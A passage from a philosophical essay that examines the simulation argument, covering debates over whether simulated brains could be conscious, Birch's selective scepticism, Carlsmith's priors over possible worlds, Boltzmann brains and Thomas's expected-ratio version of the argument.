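There was also no evolutionary pressure to keep a brain's signalling separate from its upkeep. One of Seth's examples, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals between neurons by drifting freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Another is that some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so a chip that copied a neuron's signals would partly be copying how the cell keeps itself alive. Timing also matters in a living brain, which can't stop and resume. Only the order of steps counts in a standard computation, so an operator could halt a simulated brain for a year between two steps without altering the result.

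The strongest form of the biological view denies that there is any level at which a brain's computation can be separated from everything else about it. Chalmers's principle concerns systems that share a fine-grained organisation. If only living tissue can have the organisation of a brain, the principle could be true without implying anything about computers. Chalmers made a similar point in 1995, when he said that his principle would still hold if silicon could not do a neuron's job. The simulation argument, however, would lose its support.

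Much of this evidence shows only that a brain would be hard to copy. A simulation could include nitric oxide, the chemistry of the cell and the slow oscillations if it used more computation, and Bostrom's planet-sized computer has ample spare capacity. Difficulty is a much better objection to conscious software in the next few decades than to software run by a mature civilisation. The biological view blocks the simulation argument only if even a complete simulation would feel nothing. The familiar cases of consciousness can't settle that, because people and other animals are alive and also have brains organised in particular ways. Seth does not claim to have refuted the opposing view, and he told Nautilus that he might be wrong about simulated brains.

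### Whether a simulation only describes a brain

According to MediaPost, Seth supports the further claim by noting that a computer simulation of a hurricane does not create real winds. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point by distinguishing between representing a process and realising it. A program can store the voltage at each point of a brain as a number and update the numbers very quickly. He thinks this represents an oscillation, but nothing in the machine oscillates in the way that matters.

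Chalmers answers that a running simulation is more than a description, because parts of the computer affect other parts in patterns that match those among the neurons. If the number for one neuron had been different, the numbers for its neighbours would have been different too. A book listing all the voltages has no such causal links between its numbers. The simulation therefore has the same causal structure as the brain, at least at some level of abstraction.

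Chalmers is right that something real happens in the computer. The example of a simulated hurricane, which produces no real wind, doesn't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because a simulated pocket calculator really adds. The question is whether consciousness is more like wind or addition. Chalmers accepts that the remaining disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters. Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness requires parts that stand in the right physical relations to one another, and that relations merely corresponding to those in a brain are not enough.

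Chalmers's position also needs a rule about what counts as a part. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who warns that a bucket of water might match the organisation of a brain for a moment if someone divided it up cleverly. Chalmers can exclude the bucket because he requires parts that would also have responded correctly to other inputs, and the water's parts would not have. Shiller's stricter rule is that each part must play its role through its own causal powers, and he argues that current artificial neural networks fail this test. A simulated neuron might fail it too, since a number in memory does nothing until a processor reads it.

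Chalmers suspects that surgeons may be able to replace neurons in coming decades, which would provide evidence. Replacing neurons would test Godfrey-Smith's prediction that behaviour drifts. If behaviour stayed the same, the patient would report that everything looked as it always had. But a brain with the same organisation would produce that report whether or not its experiences had changed, so the experiment would not answer Block's objection.

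### Multiplying the credences

Neither side can prove its case. Chalmers gives a calculation for a doubter who leans towards the biological view without being certain of it. She has 10% credence that conscious humanlike simulated people are possible, and 10% credence that unsimulated beings will make many of them. She multiplies these to get 1%, which assumes that the two claims are independent.

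Taken literally, the two claims can't be independent. Nobody can make many conscious simulated people unless such people are possible, so a 10% credence that many will exist already allows for the chance that they are impossible. The answer would then be 10%, not 1%. The doubter can correctly multiply her two figures, without assuming independence, if the second is her credence that many will be made *supposing that they are possible*, which is how Chalmers puts it in the interviews.

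Godfrey-Smith accepts a 10% probability for the first claim, in a broad sense, but thinks the second is extremely unlikely ("Not 10% or 1% unlikely") because feasibility and motive are connected. The simulators would have to reproduce hot showers, skateboard crashes and lungs full of smoke for billions of people. The harder that is, the more they would have to want to do it, including giving people malaria.

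Chalmers holds that simulated people who are conscious like us would matter morally much as we do, and that nobody should create them and switch them off for convenience. This gives simulators a reason to create fewer simulated people, but only if those people would be conscious. So if we think conscious simulations are possible, we should lower our estimate of how many simulations a decent civilisation would run.

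The possibility that consciousness requires only a fairly coarse copy of a brain raises the estimate, because simulated people would then be both possible and easy to run. Suppose, using invented figures, that the doubter divides her 10% into a 2% chance that conscious simulated people are possible and need little computing power, and an 8% chance that they are possible but need a great deal. She thinks there is a 30% chance that someone would make many of them in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. Her total is 0.6% plus 0.08%, or about 0.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the first case. Evidence that brains are intricate would reduce her total mainly by reducing that 2%.

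The table compares the positions, using 0.1% for what Godfrey-Smith calls extremely unlikely. The last row describes someone who is confident that simulated people could be conscious but shares the doubter's view of what simulators would do.

| | Possible | Many made, if possible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chalmers's doubter | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Godfrey-Smith | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
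| Confident about consciousness | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Godfrey-Smith's doubts about motive deserve more weight than Chalmers gives them, because the scientific and engineering simulations he offers as precedents do not hurt anybody. Still, a figure far below 1% is hard to defend, since it requires near certainty about what every mature civilisation will want. A few exceptions with large computers would be enough to produce the majority.

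Whether a 1% credence is enough to matter depends on the purpose. Chalmers wants to show that we should take the hypothesis seriously and can't know that it is false. A credence of 1% is probably enough for this, just as someone holding one of a hundred raffle tickets doesn't know that she will lose. But it has little effect on decisions unless far more would be at stake in a simulation than outside one. Godfrey-Smith points out that a credence of 25% ought to affect choices whose results we never see, such as giving money to protect a forest that we will never visit. At 1%, even if the gift would do no good in a simulation, its expected benefit would fall by only a hundredth.

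### Who can use this blocker

In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median expert put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. Someone with that view can't consistently dismiss the simulation hypothesis by arguing that software feels nothing. They need another reason, such as that civilisations go extinct before they can simulate people, or that those able to do so have no motive to.

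By contrast, someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that software can be conscious should give no more than about a 1% chance that we are simulated minds, whatever she believes about simulators' motives. She can dismiss digital minds and the pure simulation hypothesis together. She can also argue from her own case that she is conscious, so she is not software. On the podcast, Chalmers gives consciousness as the standard example of a feature that might mark us as unsimulated. A weakness of this argument is that a simulated philosopher who wasn't conscious would write the same words. She can reply that her evidence is her experience, which that philosopher lacks.

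Many people are somewhere in between, because "digital minds are possible" and "simulated humans would be conscious" are different claims. For example, some AI systems could be conscious even if simulated humans could not. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He discusses chips that communicate in spikes or compute with continuous voltages, and devices that connect living neurons to ordinary electronics. Such a machine might feel something while a conventional computer simulating an entire human brain felt nothing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers mentions a related view held by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, that no system running on the standard computer design, with its separate processor and memory, is conscious.

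A forecaster who agrees with Seth or with Tononi and Koch can expect conscious machines and still deny that we are programs on an ordinary computer. She can't dismiss the simulation hypothesis entirely, since simulators might build the special hardware that consciousness requires. But they would probably make fewer simulated people that way, since each would take more resources than a mind that is only software.

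The reverse view is that simulated humans would be conscious although AI systems are not. The neuron-replacement argument applies only to systems with the same organisation as a conscious brain, so it supports consciousness in simulated humans but gives no reason to think that a chatbot, which is organised quite differently, feels anything. Someone who accepts the argument might therefore expect every AI system of this century to be unconscious, however capable it becomes. She would forecast few digital minds in the near future, but she could not reject the idea that she is one herself on the grounds that software cannot be conscious.

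## Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

Even if software can be conscious, Bostrom needs evidence that a mature civilisation could run huge numbers of simulated people. That evidence comes from physics and engineering, which rely on observations of the world around us. If our world is simulated, we have observed only what the simulators made, and the unsimulated world may be quite different. Someone who concludes from the evidence that she is probably simulated then seems to lose her reason for trusting it.

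Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, considers the case in which we discover that people in our world create far more simulated people than there are of us. This discovery would be straightforward evidence for a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people only if we were not simulated ourselves, which the argument gives us reason to doubt.

### What a simulated physicist could learn

The physicist Max Tegmark objects that the relevant computing resources are those of the universe where the simulation runs, not those of the simulated universe. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. Weatherson (2003) makes a similar point in passing in *Are You a Sim?*, although he rejects the simulation argument on other grounds. He says that if we are simulated, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated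 people is probably higher than we would have estimated, so our estimate is a lower bound.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, explains why this doesn't work. A simulated physicist who calculates that a planet-sized computer could run billions of minds has never used such a computer. Her simulators need not have built even a virtual one, because they only have to give her experiences that make it look possible. The real laws of physics might limit computation much more than the ones she observes, and simulating her alone might take a computer the size of a galaxy. She can safely infer only that at least one civilisation could run at least one simulation. Chalmers's reply would work if our world really could run many simulated people, but a simulated world might only appear to have that capacity.

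Harris applies the same doubt to future discoveries in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. Suppose engineers find a way to run simulations with much less computing power. If they are themselves simulated, they have learned about simulated resources and still don't know how much spare capacity the ground-level computers have. Harris uses this to support his claim that civilisations would abstain from running simulations for fear of being switched off. Even if the first simulation fits, its inhabitants may run their own, and so on, until one of them overloads the ground-level computers. This assumes that those computers are finite, which is itself a claim about the ground level, though a modest one. The argument's success would also weaken it, because if nearly every civilisation abstained, few people would be simulated and few civilisations would have anything to fear.

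### Whether simulated people have our evidence

Weatherson's main objection is to the indifference principle, which sets a person's credence that she is simulated equal to the share of people who are. He asks which properties the principle should cover. It can't cover all of them, because someone who knows that she likes spaghetti westerns should ignore the share of people who do. He uses an invented property to show that restricting the principle to properties a person is unsure about doesn't help.

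Suppose a woman stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom, an experience almost nobody else has had. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who has not. If 90% of people are simulated, then almost exactly 90% are sumans, because so few people have had the experience. By the principle, the woman should be about 90% confident that she is simulated and equally confident that she is a suman. Anyone who is both has not had the experience, so she would have to be at least about 80% confident that her memory of last night is false.

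Chalmers avoids this result by counting only people whose experiences are exactly like one's own. Everyone in that group remembers the same stubbed toe, so the sumans are the unsimulated members. If 90% of the group are simulated, the other 10% are sumans, so the two figures no longer conflict.

Weatherson has a second objection that this does not answer. He grants that the principle might describe what a person should think before she takes her own evidence into account. But she should keep the same credence afterwards only if all her evidence is neutral about whether she is simulated. Some philosophers hold that when a person sees a dagger, the dagger is part of her evidence, so someone who hallucinates one has different evidence. W. V. Quine held that evidence consists of stimulation of the sense organs, and a simulated person has no eyes to stimulate. On either view, an unsimulated person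 has evidence that a simulated one lacks, even if their experiences are the same.

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers answers with an example. Suppose I have learned that 90% of the zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, and the one in front of me is real. Even if the zebra is part of my evidence, I should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. This seems right, and most philosophers who count external objects as evidence agree that other information can outweigh that evidence.

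But this example leaves out the difficulty about the ground level. In the example, I presumably learned about the holograms from a source I can trust whether or not this zebra is real. Our estimate of how many people are simulated, however, comes from the same observations that would become suspect if we were simulated.

### Bostrom's reply in two conditionals

Birch presents this difficulty as a conflict between three claims. The first is that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation. The second is that we have no evidence bearing on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that we have physical human hands. The third is that we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation. At least one of these must be false. Bostrom needs the first for his estimate of computing power and the second for the indifference principle, so he has to deny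 the third and hold that we know less about our own bodies than about the limits of computation. Birch calls this selective scepticism.

In his FAQ, Bostrom answers objections of this kind with two conditional claims:

- If we are simulated, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third of his three claims is true.
- If we are not simulated, we can take the evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning makes it very probable that at least one of the three claims is true.

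Since we either are or are not simulated, he concludes that at least one of the three claims is true.

The truth of the first conditional depends on how we word the third claim. In the FAQ, the claim is that we are almost certainly simulated. In the arithmetic of the 2003 paper, it is that nearly all people like us are simulated. Birch points out that this could be false even if we are simulated, because our simulators might have the resources to simulate only very few people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the second conditional confused because it starts from the assumption that we are not simulated, so it can't give us any reason to believe that we are.

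The two conditionals do support a list of four possibilities: we are simulated, almost no civilisations mature, almost none of the mature ones run ancestor simulations, or the high ratio holds. Birch argues that we can no longer work out from this longer list how confident to be that we are simulated. He compares our position to that of someone who is told that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, when only people without the sequence are reliably told the truth. It is unclear why that person should be at least 60% confident of carrying it.

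However, the list does limit our credences if we keep the indifference principle. Suppose someone gives 70% to the two claims on which simulations are rare. The other 30% must go either to being simulated or to being unsimulated in a world where the high ratio holds. If the high ratio means that 99% of people in our position are simulated, then under the principle at most a hundredth of that 30% can go to being unsimulated, which leaves at least 29.7% for being simulated. This calculation doesn't require evidence that the ratio is high, because it only uses what we should believe *if* it is.

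Birch's example seems different because carriers might be told any figure, so carriers need not make up 60% of the people who are told "60%". Likewise, the 99% has to be the share among people whose evidence looks like ours, not among humanlike people in general.

Bostrom's reply therefore succeeds in part. It supports the claim that we can't be confident both that the high ratio holds and that we are unsimulated, but it doesn't show which belief to give up. It also assumes that our evidence about computing could be badly misleading only if we are simulated. Chalmers says only that simulation is the most likely way for this to happen. An ordinary scientific mistake or one of the older sceptical scenarios would also make the evidence misleading.

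Birch accepts that selective scepticism would be reasonable in one unusual situation, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose I know that an unsimulated person and a simulated duplicate have exactly the same experiences, and that the unsimulated one sees the world as it is. Then I can doubt which of them I am without doubting physics, because both live in the same universe and believe the same things about it. If I knew that bananas looked a different colour to the duplicate, I could no longer trust my belief about their colour.

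Bostrom doesn't need exact duplicates if simulated people generally have evidence about computing that is as accurate as everyone else's. Birch sees no reason to expect such accuracy, since simulators could give their worlds any physics they liked. But an ancestor simulation is supposed to resemble the simulators' own past, so its physics would probably resemble theirs. Its inhabitants could then be right about the ground level without observing it. We don't know whether most simulations of people like us would be ancestor simulations.

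### Finding oneself on the map

Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument. The first starts from our standard picture of the world, which he compares to a map. If nothing prevents simulations, the map shows a few unsimulated people who seem to live in the twenty-first century and a great many simulated ones. We are supposed to realise that we can't tell which of these people we are.

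He begins with a case in which this reasoning works. You wake in a white room with the number 3 written on your hand. According to a sign, someone called Bob has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them all in identical rooms with identical signs, and given each a number from 1 to 10 drawn from a hat. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated. Your number distinguishes you from the other nine, but since Bob assigned the numbers at random, it is not evidence about whether you are simulated.

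Now suppose the sign adds that the nine simulated people are squid people with tentacles and that the unsimulated person is human. You look down and see human arms. If you believe the sign, you should conclude that you are not simulated. The nine-to-one ratio no longer matters because none of the simulated people sees what you see.

Our situation is more like the second case than it first appears. Suppose humans are the only intelligent species and will one day run enormous numbers of realistic ancestor simulations. By then, historians will have lost many details, including which books stood on Carlsmith's shelves. When he draws his map of the world, he starts with himself and the books in front of him, then adds the simulations in his future. Nobody in those simulations sees this set of books. So if he believes the map, he can tell where he is on it, just as you could when you saw your arms.

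The first type of argument therefore fails unless our standard picture includes simulated people with exactly our observations. Birch reached much the same conclusion using Elga's duplicates.

Carlsmith still thinks that pointing at a bookshelf is a bad way to show that one isn't simulated. He imagines a scientist with a scanner and a button that, when pressed, will create nine simulated people with exactly her current experiences. As she reaches for the button, she ought to suspect that she is one of the nine. He then gives the scanner a small flaw, so that the copies see different random specks of light from hers. It would be silly for her to notice a speck and conclude that she must be the original. Yet the speck plays the same part in her reasoning as the books do in Carlsmith's. He concludes that there is something right about the simulation argument that the first type fails to capture.

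### Comparing possible worlds

The second type of argument is that we should have considered other possible worlds, not that we are uncertain where we are in the world we already accept. Worlds with a similar structure deserve similar prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities we would give them before making any observations.

To explain this, Carlsmith imagines that a guardian angel questions you before you are born. She describes a world with one unsimulated twenty-first century and one realistic simulation of it, each with the same number of people. Then she shows you a photograph of a bookshelf and asks whether the shelf is more likely to be in the original or the simulation. Nothing about the books favours either, so you say the two are equally likely.

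You are born and grow up with that bookshelf. You come to think there is a 70% chance that you live in the original and that your descendants will run the simulation, and you never consider that the bookshelf might be in the simulation. The angel reminds you of your answer. Both versions of the world contain the bookshelf, so seeing it gave you no reason to change your mind, and you should give the two versions equal credence. If there are nine simulations, the bookshelf is equally likely to be in any of ten worlds, and your credence that it is in the original can't exceed 10%.

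This explains why someone might reasonably keep the general outline of our picture of the world but doubt our own place in it. Refusing to doubt our place in effect assumes in advance that these particular books would be at the ground level. This approach also avoids general scepticism. A world containing only my mind has a very different structure from the one I believe in, so I can still give it a very low prior probability.

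Suppose our government will allow simulations only of squid people, who will wrongly think that they are going to simulate some other creature. In another possible world, some other creature simulates humans, who wrongly think that they are going to simulate squid people. Before making any observations, we have no strong reason to think the first arrangement is much more likely than the second. So even if we knew for certain that nobody in our world would ever simulate a human, that might not show that we are unsimulated. Carlsmith accepts this, though he thinks simulation arguments would have persuaded fewer people if they had started with squid people.

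His first worry is that "structural similarity" depends on how we describe the worlds. Almost any two worlds look similar if we describe them vaguely enough, for example as worlds where some creatures simulate others who hold some beliefs. He compares this to a well-known puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is one half. But a cube with a side shorter than half a foot has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas up to one square foot are equally likely, the chance is one quarter.

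A similar problem arises if we plan to simulate only people who are much happier than we are. We might then be simulated by people who are more miserable than we are. To judge how likely this is, we need some idea of how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds, which we can't get by comparing structures. So we have to make some judgement about priors, and two careful people could judge differently.

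The other worry is that large numbers of simulations can outweigh almost any judgement about plausibility. Suppose you think the world where humans simulate squid people is ten times as probable as each possibility that our observations occur in a particular simulation. If there are a thousand simulations, being simulated still comes out a hundred times as probable as that world.

Carlsmith then imagines a world where scientific evidence suggests that simulations are nearly impossible, everyone has agreed never to run one, and an asteroid is about to kill us all. The alternative is a world where a vast civilisation simulates a trillion Earths whose inhabitants all see this same evidence. Even if the second world is a billion times less probable than the first, we are still a thousand times more likely to be simulated than not if each simulated Earth counts as a separate chance for our observations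 to occur. Hardly any evidence could then persuade us that we aren't simulated, and there would have been little point in estimating how much computing a brain needs.

We can block this conclusion by comparing only worlds that contain the same number of observers, as Bostrom's argument does. Worlds with very different populations differ in structure, so the second type of argument allows us to give the crowded ones an extremely low prior probability. Carlsmith remains wary because the reasoning extends so naturally to the crowded worlds. With this restriction, the second type of argument supports the same rule as Bostrom's two conditionals, that we can't both accept the high ratio and remain confident that we are unsimulated. Thomas tries to go further by replacing the high ratio with an expected ratio.

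### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms when particles come together by chance in the right arrangement, complete with apparent memories of a life it never had. This is extraordinarily rare. But some cosmological theories imply that the universe will last forever after the stars and planets are gone, in which case most brains with experiences like ours would be Boltzmann brains.

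Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, uses freak observers to challenge Bostrom's reasoning. An argument with the same structure as the simulation argument leads to the conflicting conclusion that I am a freak observer. Crawford infers that the shared pattern of reasoning is faulty, and that the existence of many simulated people is no reason to think that I am one.

Bostrom replies that the cosmological theories may be at fault. Most cosmologists now count it against a theory if it implies that most observers are Boltzmann brains. This is a fair reply, but a critic who is confident that she is unsimulated can likewise reject a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated minds, because it implies that she is probably simulated. Bostrom's argument permits this if she accepts one of his other two claims.

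The physicist Sean Carroll has a different reason for dismissing Boltzmann brains. If I am one, my memories of learning physics arose by chance, so I have no reason to believe the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains. Carroll calls the belief that I am one cognitively unstable because it undermines its own support. He concludes that without this support the hypothesis is extremely improbable again, and Chalmers follows him in *Reality+*.

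Godfrey-Smith thinks that if this reply works against Boltzmann brains, it works against the simulation hypothesis too. Someone who suspects she is simulated should suspect that her memories are fabricated. He mentions the film *Dark City*, in which experimenters regularly rewrite the memories of a city's inhabitants. If she can't trust her memories, she can't trust her beliefs about the simulators' technology or motives either. She should even doubt her memory of the last few seconds, so she can't be sure that she carried the 2 correctly in a sum.

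Godfrey-Smith does not claim that this refutes the simulation hypothesis, because he doubts Carroll's last step. If physics did predict many Boltzmann brains, many of them would work through Carroll's argument and wrongly reassure themselves. In his view, once we seriously doubt our memories, we can't reason our way back to our ordinary picture of the world. His own case against the simulation hypothesis avoids the problem by taking that picture for granted.

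Chalmers denies that the simulation hypothesis and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis are alike. If, as he argues, simulated people's everyday beliefs are mostly true, a simulated woman who remembers having breakfast really did have it, and her memory came from that event. She can therefore suspect that she is simulated and still trust her memory and her reasoning. A Boltzmann brain's memories, by contrast, do not come from the events it seems to remember. Chalmers also points out that simulators who fabricated a person's past would have to get the false memories from somewhere. To give a New Yorker detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco, they would need a detailed model of San Francisco, and might end up simulating the trip.

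This is a good reason to think that most simulated people could trust their memories, but it doesn't answer Birch's objection. The woman can be right about her breakfast and about how fast the computers in her own world run without knowing anything about the computer that is simulating her. To estimate how many simulated people there are, she needs to know what computers can do in the unsimulated world.

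## An argument from the expected number of simulated people

What Thomas calls the classic argument infers from a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people that we are probably simulated. His first change is to begin by supposing that we are not simulated. Our world is then the ground level, so we can use what we know about computing, history and human motives to estimate how many simulated people our descendants are likely to make. This estimate doesn't require us to know what computers can do in a world we have never observed, or whether our evidence would be reliable if we were simulated.

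His other change is to require only that the expected ratio be high, not that a high ratio be likely. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning a million pounds has an expected prize of a thousand pounds, though it will almost certainly win nothing. Likewise, the expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is almost certainly zero.

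Thomas concludes that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, which is a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. Someone who gives one-third credence to a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people can accept everything Bostrom argues and still think she is twice as likely to be unsimulated as simulated.

### The premises

Thomas takes as his reference class the people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. He works with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another, so that odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%. Let S be the claim that I am simulated, U the claim that I am an unsimulated person, C the claim that I belong to the reference class, and V my total evidence. Let X be the number of simulated people in the class divided by the number of unsimulated ones. The premises are:

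1. Supposing that I am unsimulated, the expected ratio is high. In symbols, Exp(X | V, U) is high, where Exp is the sum of every possible ratio multiplied by its probability given V and U.
2. Credence follows frequency within the class. If I know only that I belong to the class and that the ratio is r, the odds that I am simulated are r to 1: Odds(S : U | C, X = r) = r.
3. The rest of my evidence is mostly irrelevant. It changes neither the odds that I am simulated, so that Odds(S : U | V) = Odds(S : U | C), nor the expected ratio if I am not, so that Exp(X | V, U) = Exp(X | C, U).

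Together the second and third premises imply the key inequality:

Odds(S : U | V) ≥ Exp(X | V, U)

In words, the odds that I am simulated are at least as high as the ratio I would expect if I were not simulated. By the first premise, this ratio is high, so the odds are high too.

Thomas supports the first premise with Bostrom's estimates of computing power. Our descendants may well never simulate the twenty-first century, but if they did, they could do it an enormous number of times with almost none of their computing power, even on a whim. The second premise is Bostrom's indifference principle applied to this class. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the argument for general readers, gives a case where a step like the third fails. One smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, but if a test shows that a smoker carries a gene that raises the risk, her chance is higher than one in fifteen.

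### A worked example

Suppose all I know about myself is that I belong to the class. If I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no simulated people and a 10% chance that it contains 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas then compares three cases. The weights in the table are relative to the middle case, which has a weight of 1.

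| Case | Weight | Source of the weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated people, and I am unsimulated | 9 | 90% against 10%, if I am unsimulated | 8% |
| 100 for each unsimulated person, and I am unsimulated | 1 | Starting point | 1% |
| 100 for each unsimulated person, and I am simulated | 100 | Credence follows frequency | 91% |

The two cases in which I am unsimulated have a combined weight of 10, and the case in which I am simulated has a weight of 100. The odds that I am simulated are therefore at least 10 to 1, which matches the expected ratio.

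The general proof repeats this for every possible ratio. By the second premise, being simulated in a world with ratio r is r times as probable as being unsimulated in a world with that ratio. Adding over all the ratios gives

Pr(S | C) ≥ Σ r × Pr(U, X = r | C) = Pr(U | C) × Exp(X | C, U)

and dividing by Pr(U | C) turns the left side into odds. The third premise then lets us replace C with V. The result is "at least" and not "exactly" because the sum leaves out some ways of being simulated. If squid people at the ground level simulated humans, for example, the class would contain no unsimulated people and X would have no finite value.

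### Small chances of vast numbers

Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a one in 10,000 chance that our descendants will run a million simulations of the twenty-first century, each with as many people as the original. That probability takes into account every obstacle, including the possibilities that software can't be conscious, that civilisation collapses, and that nobody wants to run the simulations. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is still 100 to 1, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 100 to 1. One in 10,000 is also the combined probability calculated earlier for a sceptic such as Godfrey-Smith, where it seemed to make the hypothesis negligible.

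Anyone who gives digital minds even a modest chance therefore has to take the argument seriously. They can't dismiss it just because conscious simulations of people like us will probably never exist, since it already allows for that. Someone who thinks software can be conscious and computing will be cheap needs a strong reason to put the chance of a million simulated centuries far below one in a million.

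This is a strength in that the argument does not require accurate knowledge of what mature civilisations want, which nobody has. If we judge the simulations ten times less likely, the odds stay the same if there would be ten times as many of them. It is also a warning sign, because the result depends almost entirely on the part of the forecast we know least about. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one in 10,000 chance that our descendants will do something from a one in 10 billion chance. With a million simulations, the first gives an expected ratio of 100 and the second an expected ratio of one in 10,000.

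Very large numbers make this worse, and they can produce strange results even if the class is finite, as Thomas assumes. In Carlsmith's world, simulations are nearly impossible according to the science, and an asteroid is about to hit. Suppose, with invented figures, that perfectly calibrated forecasters there assume they are unsimulated and see a one in a trillion chance that humanity will survive and make a thousand trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 1,000. Carlsmith doesn't think the people trying to stop the asteroid could now relax.

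The argument also makes improbable claims nearly certain. In the worked example, the probability that there are many simulated people is 10% if I am unsimulated, but about 92% overall. Now suppose that, if I am unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that software can be conscious and, if it can, a 10% chance that someone will run a million simulations. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 1,000, so my overall credence that software can be conscious should be about 99.9%, even though I have learned nothing about brains or computers. It seems wrong to settle a question in the philosophy of mind by counting people.

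### Whether credence has to follow frequency

Thomas calls the second premise relatively uncontroversial, but Adlam (2024) rejects it in *Against Self-Location*. Someone who wakes without an alarm is unsure what time it is, but a biological process determined when she would wake, and she can base her credences on what she knows about that process. Adlam contrasts this with Elga's case of a man who believes he is Dr Evil and learns that somebody has made a duplicate of Dr Evil with exactly the same experiences. No process placed him in one body or the other, and once we have described the original and the duplicate, there are no further physical facts.

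Adlam concludes that in cases of the second kind rationality requires only consistency, so either a high or a low credence in being simulated is permissible. In her view, betting arguments don't help, because the right bet depends on the bettor's goals. If the goal is for as many people as possible to win, everyone should bet with the majority, but no one has to have that goal.

Adlam also considers an argument from certainty. On this argument, if none of the people with my experiences were simulated, I could be certain that I was not, so if one in a thousand of them is simulated, I should be nearly certain that I am not. She answers that the certainty in the first case would come from knowing that my experiences are incompatible with being simulated. If even one simulated person has those experiences, they are compatible with being simulated, so the second case is not a slightly weaker version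 of the first.

The people in Thomas's class live on variants of Earth and do not all have the same experiences, so his case is not quite the same as Dr Evil's. Adlam replies that the ratio therefore matters less, because I can ask directly whether my own experiences are compatible with being simulated.

The lack of a physical process alone can't make every credence equally reasonable. No physical process determines the trillionth digit of pi, yet someone with no information about it should have about 10% credence that it is a 7. In Carlsmith's ten identical rooms, it is hard to believe that a 1% credence in being simulated is as reasonable as 90%. Adlam's objection would also defeat Bostrom's argument, so it is no reason to prefer his classic version to this one.

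### Which people to count

The first and third premises are in tension. Thomas could make the third trivially true by defining the class as everyone with exactly my evidence, but the expected ratio would then be low. If I am unsimulated, the class always has me as an unsimulated member, while every detail added to its definition removes simulated ones. If there are a million simulated Earths, and only one in a billion such worlds contains somebody with exactly my evidence, the expected ratio is about 1 to 1,000. The inequality then implies only that the odds that I am simulated are at least 1 to 1,000, which is too weak to be useful. It does not show that I am unsimulated, since the actual odds could be far higher.

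A class that includes most people who have ever lived has the opposite problem. The expected ratio may be high, but the definition leaves out a great deal that I know about myself, some of which may be relevant. The class "minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth" is a compromise. Its definition can include how physics, computing and the course of civilisation appear to us, but leave out a person's name and address, which seem irrelevant. Thomas argues that a dull life need not be evidence against being simulated, even if simulators prefer interesting people, because somebody might simulate a whole world, dull people included, for the sake of its interesting inhabitants.

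He finds the size of the universe the most troubling case. We ordinarily say we know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for much of that time. A simulated universe would probably only appear that way. If the class includes only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, it contains few simulated people, and the first premise fails. Without that restriction, I have further evidence that I am unsimulated, and the third premise fails.

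A large enough ratio of simulated to unsimulated people can make up for a small failure of the third premise. If the extra evidence is 1,000 times as likely for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one, odds of a million to one that we are simulated fall to 1,000 to one. But if no simulated universe is really vast and lifeless, knowing that our universe really is would prove that we are unsimulated, however large the ratio.

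Thomas mentions that one could argue on empirical grounds that the expected ratio is high even among people in truly vast universes. Otherwise he sees three ways out:

- My evidence might consist only of how things appear to me. The class can then include everyone whose universe appears vast and lifeless, which hardly lowers the expected ratio.
- My evidence might be what I know, but I might not know that the universe is vast. Bostrom suggested this for worlds with a high ratio, where most people's perceptions mislead them. Thomas can't simply borrow the suggestion, since his argument doesn't assume a high ratio. He argues instead that the general appearances already make it likely that I am simulated, and so unlikely that my universe is as vast as it looks. That might be enough to stop me from knowing that it is.
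- If I am unsimulated, I may know that the universe is vast, and my evidence may then support being unsimulated. But the appearances still suggest that I am not in that fortunate position. A reasonable but fallible person might therefore give up the belief, or adopt credences that differ from what her evidence supports.

The first way out is the simplest, but it depends on a disputed theory of evidence, and Thomas prefers the rival theory. He admits that he has no compelling argument for the second. It is less circular than it looks, though, because he needs only the part of the third premise about the expected ratio to show that the appearances favour being simulated, and the size of the universe doesn't undermine that part. Thomas concedes the most with the third. He set out to show that our evidence supports being simulated, but this would show only that it may be reasonable to think we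 are simulated even when our evidence supports the opposite. The same tension over the class is one reason he denies that finding a laboratory full of simulations would necessarily raise the odds that we are simulated.

### Whether the argument forgets its own lesson

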